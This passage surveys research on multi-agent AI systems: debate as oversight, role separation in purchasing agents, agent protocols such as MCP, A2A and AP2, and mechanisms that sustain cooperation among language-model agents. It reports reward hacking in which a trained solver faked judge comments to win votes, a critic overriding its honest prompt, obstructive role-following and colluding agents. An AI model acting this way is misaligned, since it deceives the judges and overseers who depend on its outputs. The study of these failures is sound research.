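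In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from a single adviser. The opposing role seems to help people, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing.

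Results with AI judges depend on which model fills the role. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

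In debate, it also matters which agents serve as advocates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect described in its title. The formal model above considers only whether an agent can perform an act, but in debate it also matters how well the agent performs it compared with the agents in the other roles.

A skilled advocate can also win for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI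 judge, so an ordinary debate may be less distorted. But training a debater to win would select for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that do train to win. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward.) One model played both roles. As "Alice" it solved a maths problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction *r* of votes that called the answer correct, and Bob's was 1 − *r*.

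Without Bob, Alice learned to win votes with wrong answers, such as by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed a bit less than half of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

The rewards shaped the agents' behavior more than the prompts did. One version of Bob's prompt described an "honest broker" who should confirm correct solutions, but after training Bob attacked them anyway. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and Alice went back to solving the problems. If agents will learn on the job, a role's rewards probably matter more than its prompt.

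Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of Bob's critiques because, in early runs without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every time. A cap of up to 150 words restored the balance but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors.

Cooperation may sometimes be a better design than opposition. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to a few simpler points that the judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

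### Separate agents for requesting, approving and paying

An agent that handles all of a company's purchases can invent a supplier and send it money. Suppose the company splits the work among three agents. The requester says what to buy, from whom and at what price. The approver checks the need, the price and the supplier. The payer sends the money once the approver has agreed. Each agent has access only to what its role requires.

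The rules need careful wording. Tomic and colleagues define "before" so that it only restricts the order of acts that take place. Under the rule "approve before paying", paying for a purchase that nobody ever approves is therefore not a violation, so the company also needs an obligation norm that requires the approval.

Even with good wording, the separation stops some frauds and not others.

| Attempted fraud | Does the separation block it? |
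|---|---|
| The requester orders from a fake supplier that it controls | Yes, if the approver checks suppliers against a record the requester can't edit |
| The approver invents a purchase | Yes, because it can't file requests |
| The payer sends the money to a different account | Only if the bank's software compares the account with the approved one |
| The requester splits a $9,000 order into ten $900 orders because the approver only checks prices above $1,000 | No, unless someone checks the total |
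| The supplier sends an invoice but no goods | No, this takes a fourth role that confirms deliveries |
| The requester and the approver share the proceeds | No |

Separating roles works best against an agent that acts alone and needs another agent's output to succeed. It does little against agents that collude, or against a trick that no role is responsible for catching.

Honest agents can also fail together. Suppose the approver and then the payer check each request, and each misses 10% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of false requests get through (0.1 × 0.1). If both agents run on the same model and miss the same requests, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing.

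Boer and Sileno expect this problem whenever one model both writes and verifies. They argue that a verifier needs some independence, such as access to only part of what the writer knows. As evidence that models favour their own work, they cite a 2025 study by Xu, Li and Jiang, in which job applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model as the recruiter were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. A rule that no agent may hold two roles does not prevent this bias, since two copies of one model count as two agents.

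### Agents that do not care about the result

An agent can do its job without caring whether the group succeeds. Under *Teamwork* and the SharedPlans theory, this would not count as acting together. The philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account of shared agency also requires each participant to intend that the group perform the action. Shapiro (2011) argues in *Massively Shared Agency* that this requirement is too strict.

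In Shapiro's example, Abel wants his house painted and offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that it makes no difference to him, since he'll get his money anyway. Baker clearly doesn't intend that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, they will have intentionally painted it together. Shapiro thinks most large organisations depend on people like Baker, such as a programmer at Microsoft who works for the salary and doesn't care whether the product succeeds.

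On Shapiro's account, a group acts together when it follows a shared plan. Someone has to design the plan at least partly for the members of the group, and each member has to accept it. The members then follow their own parts and settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this is common knowledge. Accepting the plan includes committing to let the others do their parts. Baker can therefore accept the plan while being indifferent, but he would not count as having accepted it if a rival had hired him to ruin Charlie's work.

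Baker's indifference is still a problem when Charlie threatens to leave, because Baker won't step in to paint or warn Abel. A driver in Levesque and colleagues' convoy would have passed on the news. Abel therefore has to watch the work himself or change the terms. Shapiro notes that paying the painters only once the whole house is finished would give both of them a reason to see it done.

### Obeying the letter of a role

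An approver that wants to stop purchases can keep asking for one more document. Each request fits its duty to check, so the approver breaks no rule. Tomic and colleagues mention that a norm can include a deadline, which would rule out endless delay, but the approver could still wait until the last day and refuse for a flimsy reason.

Kenton's Bob did something similar. He sometimes identified steps that Alice had skipped and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Both kinds of critique fit Bob's role, which was to argue that the solution was wrong.

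A duty to tell the truth would not solve this either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can lead a judge to a chosen interpretation by how it frames truthful evidence. The company could let the requester appeal to a manager after a second demand for documents, but the manager would need to know enough about the purchase to tell whether the demands were obstructive or careful.

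### Conflicting roles and cases nobody foresaw

The formal models differ on whether one agent can hold two roles. Tomic and colleagues forbid it, AGR allows it, and MOISE+ lets the designer specify which roles are compatible. The call centre's receptionist can safely distribute requests as well, but making the purchasing system's requester its approver too would remove the separation between requesting and approving.

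Some conflicts are harder to see in advance. Suppose an agent negotiates for one company and advises another, and its first role requires it to disclose a price that its second requires it to keep secret. Boer and Sileno note that a single organisation can usually resolve such conflicts with a rule for which norm takes priority. The two companies may share no such rule, so using two agents is safer.

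A role's duties can also fail to cover a new situation. Suppose a supplier goes bankrupt after the approver has approved a purchase but before the payer has sent the money. The payer's duty is to pay for approved purchases, and nobody thought to add an exception for bankruptcy, so an agent that cares only about its role has no reason to hold the money back.

Shapiro uses authority to deal with gaps in a plan. Participants can fill the gaps themselves, but others may contest what they decide, and someone with authority can settle the matter by giving an order. Boer and Sileno similarly argue that institutions exist to handle what designers could not anticipate, so an automated decision needs a way for objections to reach someone with the power to change it.

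The company could therefore also require the payer to stop and ask a manager whenever something important changes. That would work for the bankruptcy if the payer heard about it and recognised that it mattered, but nothing else in its role requires it to follow news about suppliers.

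## Protocols that do not depend on the agents' motives

The payer can hold back money from a bankrupt supplier only if somebody tells it about the bankruptcy, and agents with different owners may have no reason to pass on such news. They can, however, agree on a protocol, a public specification of which messages and actions may follow which, and what they count as. A protocol has three layers:

- format: what a message must contain, such as an item, a price and an expiry date in a price quote
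- order: which messages may follow which, so that a buyer can accept a quote only after the seller has sent one
- meaning: what a message commits its sender to, such as delivering at the quoted price if the buyer accepts in time.

The meaning of a message can depend on the sender's role. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee, who can make something a foul by saying "foul", while a player cannot.

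Self-interest is often enough to make agents follow a protocol's rules on message format and order. A seller loses sales if buyers can't read the format of its quotes. It is harder to make agents keep the commitments their messages express, because a seller that takes payment and delivers nothing may profit.

### The Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, introduced a way for the nodes of a network to share out work by negotiation, and demonstrated it on a distributed sensing problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts its four steps for language-model agents:

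1. Announcement: a manager describes a task to possible contractors and explains how it will judge their bids.
2. Bids: each contractor estimates how long the task would take it, what resources it would need and how confident it is.
3. Award: the manager gives the task to the best bidder.
4. Report: the contractor does the work and sends back the result.

Suppose a manager wants a dataset cleaned, and the job would cost agent A 4, agent B 6 and agent C 9. If the agents belong to one team, they bid these costs, A gets the job, and the team spends 4. The manager doesn't need to know how any of the agents works. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presented this bidding protocol as a framework for cooperative problem solving, where honest bids are a reasonable assumption.

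If the three agents have different owners and each tries to maximise its pay minus its cost, they can gain by misstating their costs. Whether they overstate or understate them depends on what the manager pays the winner.

| Winner's pay | Profitable lie | What can happen | True cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Overstate the cost to avoid the work | A and B both bid 12, so C gets the job with an honest bid of 9 | 9 |
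| A fixed fee of 10 | Understate the cost to win the work | C bids 1, gets the job and makes a profit of 1 | 9 |
| Whatever it bid | Overstate the cost to raise the pay | A bids 7, not expecting B to bid 6.50 | 6 |

In all three cases the agents send well-formed messages in the right order, and the job still costs more than 4. A contractor can also bid for everything and then carry out only the most profitable jobs. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser dealt with this in 1995 by extending the protocol so that the parties fix in advance what a contractor pays for backing out.

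*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a signed log that records, before any work begins, which agent accepted which task and under what penalties. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a sealed-bid auction in which only the auctioneer sees the bids before the auction closes. Each bid comes with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change to the bid.

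The log stops an agent from denying that it accepted a task, and the hash stops it from revising its bid undetected. Neither stops it from misstating its cost, so both proposals rely on payments or penalties that make honesty profitable. The next section covers these.

### What a message commits its sender to

A signed log of accepted tasks is useful only if the agents agree on what accepting a task means. KQML and its successor FIPA-ACL, the standard agent languages of the 1990s and early 2000s, defined message types such as "ask" and "tell" by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. KQML's formal definitions drew on Cohen and Levesque's theory of intention.

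When a message's meaning is defined by the sender's beliefs and intentions, outsiders can't check whether the sender is using it correctly. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) points out that there is no principled way to attribute beliefs or intentions to an arbitrary piece of software. The approach does work for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language that represents beliefs and intentions explicitly, but agents from different companies are unlikely to all use it.

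In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Munindar Singh developed an alternative that defines messages by the public commitments they create. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) writes a commitment as *C*(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*), which means that the debtor *x* commits to the creditor *y* to bring about the result *u* if the condition *r* becomes true.

Suppose a seller's agent quotes $400 for 50 sensors, with payment due by Wednesday and delivery by Friday. The quote creates this commitment:

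*C*(seller, buyer, buyer pays $400 by Wednesday, seller delivers 50 sensors by Friday)

If the buyer pays on Tuesday, the condition is met and the seller is unconditionally committed to deliver by Friday. If the sensors arrive on Thursday, the seller has discharged its commitment. If they haven't arrived by the end of Friday, the seller has violated it. If the buyer never pays, the offer lapses and neither side has committed a violation. *Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (2024) states some of these steps as formal rules that a program can apply to a record of events.

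If messages create commitments, anyone with the messages and the records of payment and delivery can work out what happened. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) contrasts this approach with the older view that an agent sending a promise commits itself only to having the intention. On the older view, a seller that sincerely means to deliver and then forgets has used the language correctly, whereas under the commitment approach its sincerity makes no difference.

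The records have to be precise, though. If the buyer places two orders for 50 sensors each and then sends one payment of $400, the agents need to know which order the payment is for. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) therefore argues that each commitment needs an identifier tied to the item and price of the purchase.

Commitments also work best for results that both sides can observe. A buyer can easily check whether 50 sensors arrived, but will find it much harder to check whether an agent hired to write a report considered all the evidence. Even when a violation is clear, identifying it doesn't get the buyer's money back, so groups also need sanctions (covered in a later section).

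### What today's protocols standardise

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes an agent that buys an urgently needed ingredient for a restaurant manager. The agent reads the restaurant's inventory through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. It gets prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets independent agents delegate tasks to one another. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) then structures the checkout, and AP2, a payment protocol, carries proof that the restaurant authorised the purchase.

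Companies created these protocols, but industry bodies now govern several of them (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025; FIDO Alliance, 2026; Linux Foundation, 2026).

| Protocol | Contributed by | Governing body in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, since December 2025 |
| A2A | Google | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 |
| AP2 | Google | FIDO Alliance, a body for authentication standards, since April 2026; members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group |
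| x402, for payments within web requests | Coinbase | x402 Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, operating since July 2026 |

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, back A2A. As in the file-format game, even rivals can gain from using the same format.

MCP mostly specifies the format of messages. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request carries the protocol version, the client's identity, the name of the tool and its inputs, and the server can read it without a record of earlier requests. MCP also has a few rules about the order of messages. For instance, if a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached.

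A2A has more rules about order. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent publishes a card describing its skills, and that each task has a state, such as submitted, working, waiting for input, completed or rejected. An agent that tries to cancel a completed task gets an error. The agents do not see each other's models, memory or plans, so they couldn't check a message's meaning if it depended on another agent's beliefs and intentions.

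A2A leaves most of the meaning of agents' claims undefined. A task counts as "completed" when the agent doing the work marks it completed, even if the work is bad. A signature on an agent's card shows that nobody has altered the card, but not that the agent has the skills listed. A signed card can therefore mislead a client, as a false bid can in the Contract Net.

Researchers differ somewhat on how well A2A helps agents understand each other's messages. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that MCP and A2A standardise only the outer format of a message, so an agent can parse a request to book a flight and still have to guess what it means. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compares 18 protocols and finds that A2A is one of the few with fairly explicit support for clarifying or verifying what a message means. Both papers mainly address shared understanding,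 but two agents can understand a quote in the same way without knowing whether it binds the seller.

Agents can add such rules through extensions to A2A, and UCP and AP2 can both work as extensions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* comes closest to defining public commitments, though only for purchases. The merchant signs the checkout, so it cannot later deny its offer. The user signs one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, or signs limits within which the shopping agent may complete both alone. The merchant and the payment companies verify the mandates with ordinary code instead of a language model, and return receipts.

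The AP2 specification treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker, so its checks do not depend on the agent's motives. However, it lets a single company hold several or all of its five roles, which removes much of the protection that separate roles provide. If the restaurant's fish arrives spoiled, the signed records can serve as evidence of what each side agreed to, but the specification does not cover how to resolve the dispute.

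### The Ripple Effect Protocol

A supplier can learn from a signed order what a customer wants now, but not what the customer will want if conditions change. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose that agents also share "sensitivities", statements of how their decisions would change. In their example, an agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved.

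The Ripple Effect Protocol (REP) works in rounds. In each round, an agent:

1. receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities
2. makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity, based on its private constraints and a few "coordination variables", such as a target inventory
3. updates those variables using its neighbours' sensitivities.

Each agent updates its coordination variables by the rule *θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ*<sub>old</sub> + Agg(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>*), where *θ* stands for the variables and *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>* for its neighbours' sensitivities. Agg combines the sensitivities into an adjustment, and can be a numerical rule, such as a weighted average, or a language model that summarises text. If the group must agree on a single proposal, such as a meeting time, REP adds a step that takes the median of all the agents' variables.

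Chopra and colleagues tested REP on the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer form a supply chain. Each agent sees only its own inventory and its neighbour's orders, and deliveries take time. When demand rises, each agent tends to over-order, and the swings in orders grow further up the chain. In the experiment, customer demand doubled in round 4 of 20. Orders settled within three or four rounds with REP, compared with more than ten for agents that shared their decisions and reasoning without sensitivities. The chain's total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251 (41.8%). It was $4,680 with numerical instead of textual sensitivities.

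In *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), the cost under a central controller with full information is $2,619. If the set-ups are comparable, REP closed about two-thirds of the gap in cost between the baseline and central control.

The second test used Fishbanks, a game in which fishing companies share a stock of fish that regrows slowly. Each company earns more by sending more boats, but the stock collapses if too many companies do this. With 12 companies over eight seasons, REP improved a sustainability index by 25.2% and the health of the fish population by 28.9%, and the companies avoided the small losses that the baseline agents made. The stock stayed viable for two seasons longer but still collapsed.

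Chopra later described a longer run with six companies and 35 rounds. With or without REP, the agents quickly overfished, and the stock fell from about 2,500 to below 200. The REP agents then cut back at roughly the same time, which let the stock recover.

| Result after 35 rounds | Baseline | REP |
|---|---|---|
| Fish remaining | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

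The 2025 experiments had only three to five trials per configuration, and every agent used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. Chopra and colleagues use the label "A2A" for a baseline style of communication in which agents share their decisions and reasoning. Agents can also send sensitivities over the actual A2A standard, so the results are not evidence against it.

### Signals between rivals

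Chopra and colleagues assume the agents are cooperative and not malicious, and leave the problem of agents misreporting their sensitivities to future work. Their assumption fits the Beer Game, where the agents' incentives were aligned. It is more doubtful in Fishbanks, where each company wants the others to hold back, regardless of its own plans.

Suppose two companies face the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where cooperating means sending few boats. A company that plans to send many gets 3 if the other sends few and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 + 2*q*, where *q* is the probability that the other sends few. If admitting its plan makes *q* 0.2, it can expect 1.4. If it claims that it will send few as long as the other does, and this raises *q* to 0.8, it can expect 2.6. A company that really will do this also gains from making the claim. Since both kinds of company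 make the claim, a rational listener learns nothing from it.

Chopra describes REP's signals as neither commitments nor promises. They may have worked in Fishbanks because the agents did not try to exploit them. Newer models might exploit them, since recent models defected far more consistently than GPT-4o in *CoopEval*.

Supply chains have the same problem when their members have separate owners. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 units and divides them in proportion to what two retailers say they will need. Each needs 80, so if both report honestly, each gets 50. If one says 120 instead, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both say 120, each gets 50 again, but the manufacturer plans for demand of 240 when real demand is 160.

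When two agents' interests are purely opposed, even an honest signal harms its sender. In the first section's game, where one agent tries to hide data from another, any hint about the format it chose helps the other agent read the data. Signals work better between agents that prefer different file formats but both lose from a mismatch, because an agent has no reason to switch formats once the other believes its announcement.

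A protocol can also limit what an agent gains by exaggerating. If five agents propose ticket prices of $8, $10, $12, $14 and $20, the median is $12. If the first agent proposes $1 instead of $8, the median stays at $12, while the average falls from $12.80 to $11.40. REP's median step might discourage some exaggeration, but it wouldn't help in Fishbanks, where each company decides how many boats to send.

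A fishing company could publicly commit to sending at most four boats next season if every other company sends at most four this season. Anyone who could count the boats could check whether it kept this commitment, but the company would still need a reason to keep it.

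## Incentives that make cooperation pay for self-interested agents

A fishing company will keep a promise to send at most four boats if breaking it would cost more than the extra fish are worth. A designer who can't change what the companies want may be able to raise that cost, for instance by letting them see each other's catches and respond next season, or by offering them a contract with a penalty for breaking the promise. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls such a change a cooperation mechanism. It changes whom an agent meets, what the agent knows or what agreements it can make, without changing its preferences.

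Developers can also try to change agents' preferences by prompting them to be generous or training them on moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues object that this depends on developers and users choosing to do it. They count something as a cooperation mechanism only if it leaves agents free to act as they could before and adds no payoffs of its own. This excludes a sponsor who pays everyone to cooperate.

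Talking beforehand does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. Neither does letting one agent publicly commit to a move or having a third party recommend moves to both, because each agent still does better by defecting.

### The prisoner's dilemma, solved three ways

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, two agents decide whether to check each other's data. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

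Suppose the agents play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that they play again. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect a total of

2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)

An agent that defects now gets 3 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

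Multiplying both totals by 1 − *δ* shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, which means *δ* ≥ ½. If the chance of another round is 0.8, cooperating earns a total of 10 and defecting earns 7. If it is 0.3, cooperating earns about 2.86 and defecting about 3.43. The threat is credible because an agent whose partner will always defect does best by defecting too.

Cooperation holds only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round because they couldn't be punished afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Under grim trigger, one accidental defection also ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, lets a partner make amends, and it did well in Robert Axelrod's tournaments. Its threshold is the same as grim trigger's,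 because an agent that defects once and then makes amends gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, which is better for it only if *δ* is below ½.

Agents that will never meet again can sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent an amount *t*. If both defect, the payments cancel. When Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. When Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if *t* is more than 1. With a payment of 1.5, the game becomes:

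| | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent 1: defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both agents have a reason to sign, because each can expect a payoff of 2 with the contract and 1 without it. If both cooperate, neither pays anything. But the contract has to bind both of them. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 result that payments each agent promises on its own do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

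A mediator can solve the problem without payments. This third party announces in advance how it will act for any agent that delegates to it. For example, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.

| | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect | Agent 2: delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
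| **Agent 1: delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Agent 2 delegates to the mediator, Agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating, 1 by defecting and 2 by also delegating, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, since an agent never gets less by delegating than by defecting. However, the agents have to trust the mediator to act as announced, and the mediator needs the power to move for them.

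### Reputation

Many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice. They can still have a reason to cooperate if future partners can see their records, as buyers in an online marketplace can see a seller's ratings.

Under one rule that works, every agent starts in good standing and permanently loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that breaks the rule gains 1 now and gets at least 1 less in every later round, so the threshold for cooperation is still a ½ chance of another round.

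An agent needs a lot of information to follow this rule. Suppose it meets a partner that defected in its last round. The partner has lost its good standing if its victim was in good standing, but if the victim had already lost that standing, the partner was following the rule. To tell which case applies, the agent needs the victim's record and may also need the records of the victim's earlier partners.

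### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in a wide class of games. Let *e* be an equilibrium of a normal-form game, and let *a* be a combination of actions that every agent strictly prefers to it:

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) > *u<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) for every agent *i*

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s payoff. By the theorem, once a mechanism is in place, the agents can get the payoffs *u*(*a*) in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Such an equilibrium therefore cannot depend on threats that an agent would not carry out. In the prisoner's dilemma, *e* is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation.

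Contracts and mediation can sustain cooperation without any further condition on future rounds. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and agents must be able to see what others did in the past. Reputation also requires them to see the whole chain of records. For agents that see only their partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the equilibrium may depend on threats that are not credible.

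The proofs use versions of grim trigger, and economists already knew most of the ideas. The theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but as Tewolde notes, language models may fail to recognise it, choose it or carry it out.

### How language models used the mechanisms

To find out, Tewolde and colleagues ran the *CoopEval* experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counting the two Gemini settings as separate models. The six models played each other in four social dilemmas:

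- the prisoner's dilemma above
- a public goods game, in which three agents can pay into a pool that grows by half before they split it equally, so each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the payer
- the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other, down to the lowest price
- a trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest more and the other decides whether to share the returns.

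They also played the stag hunt, a coordination game in which both agents do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt alone for a smaller, certain payoff. The researchers disguised the names of the games and actions, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

Each round of the repeated games had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and the agents saw the last three rounds. In theory, that is enough for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains only 1, while just three rounds of punishment by partners lower the defector's expected payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952. For contracts and mediation, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

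The table shows average scores across the four social dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after simulated selection, which the researchers could not calculate for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 0.227 | – |
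| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts probably did well because they change the payoffs explicitly. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed would have made cooperating at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other agents did. A single good proposal was often enough, since the agents could all adopt it.

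Contracts can also redistribute payoffs. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have got from universal cooperation, while Claude scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, though the margin of error was wide. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

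Mediation was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Repeating the game worked much better in the prisoner's dilemma, where the models averaged 1.77 out of 2, than in the public goods game, where they averaged 1.17 on a scale from 1 (all defect) to 1.5 (all cooperate). With three players, it is harder to punish the defector without also hurting the cooperator.

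In theory, reputation should work about as well as repetition, but the models used it poorly. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Giving them more records made things worse, although the theorem relies on those records. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, even though the incentive to cooperate is weaker then. Tewolde suggests that agents find it easier to understand a contract or a mediator than to interpret a long history. A shared rule for judging that history, which the experiments did not provide, might help.

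The best mechanism depends on the game, and the ranking was different in the stag hunt. Average payoffs there, out of 5, were 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.89 and 4.96 with the two kinds of reputation. Agents in a stag hunt only need confidence that their partner will cooperate, and a complicated contract may distract them from that.

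### Cooperation under selection pressure

People are likely to keep using agents that earn more and drop agents that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this over 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of each model. At each step, models that scored better against the current population gained share.

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the one frequent cooperator, and the average score fell even closer to 0. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. This happened because agents that misunderstood the mechanism, or defected when defecting did not benefit them, became a smaller share of the population, not because the models learned. In the public goods game under contracts, for instance, Qwen had the second-best score at first but the second-worst after selection, once there were fewer partners for it to exploit.

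This is good evidence that cooperation under these mechanisms does not depend on the agents being naive, at least in simple games. It is weaker evidence about open markets, where developers can build agents to exploit a mechanism. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each combination of models ran only three times, so the researchers rely on the averages. Tewolde calls the ranking a starting point, because the experiments tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. The score measures only what the players get, so a price-fixing deal would count as a success.

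### Paying agents to bid honestly

Contracts and mediators suit small groups that can discuss a specific problem. When many agents could do a job, a designer can use an auction instead.

In the earlier Contract Net example, cleaning a dataset would cost agent A 4, agent B 6 and agent C 9, and the agents could gain by misstating these costs. Suppose the manager gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. If all bid honestly, A wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2.

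In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, a manager gives a job to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. Suppose the job costs agent A 4 and agent B 6, and each bids its cost. A wins and is paid 6. A cannot raise its pay by bidding more, because its pay depends on B's bid, and it loses the job if it bids above 6. If B bids 3 to win the job, it is paid 4 for work that costs it 6. Honest bidding is therefore at least as good for each agent as any alternative, whatever the others bid. The job goes to the agent with the lowest cost, though the manager pays 6 for work that costs 4. The auction stops working if B agrees to bid 9 in return for a share of A's extra profit.

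The prospect of future jobs may also affect how agents behave now. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) puts language models in a simulated labour market where workers have ratings. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market by aggressively underbidding, while Gemini 2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training to build its reputation. Both strategies give up some immediate profit for the chance to earn more later.

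### Economy of Minds

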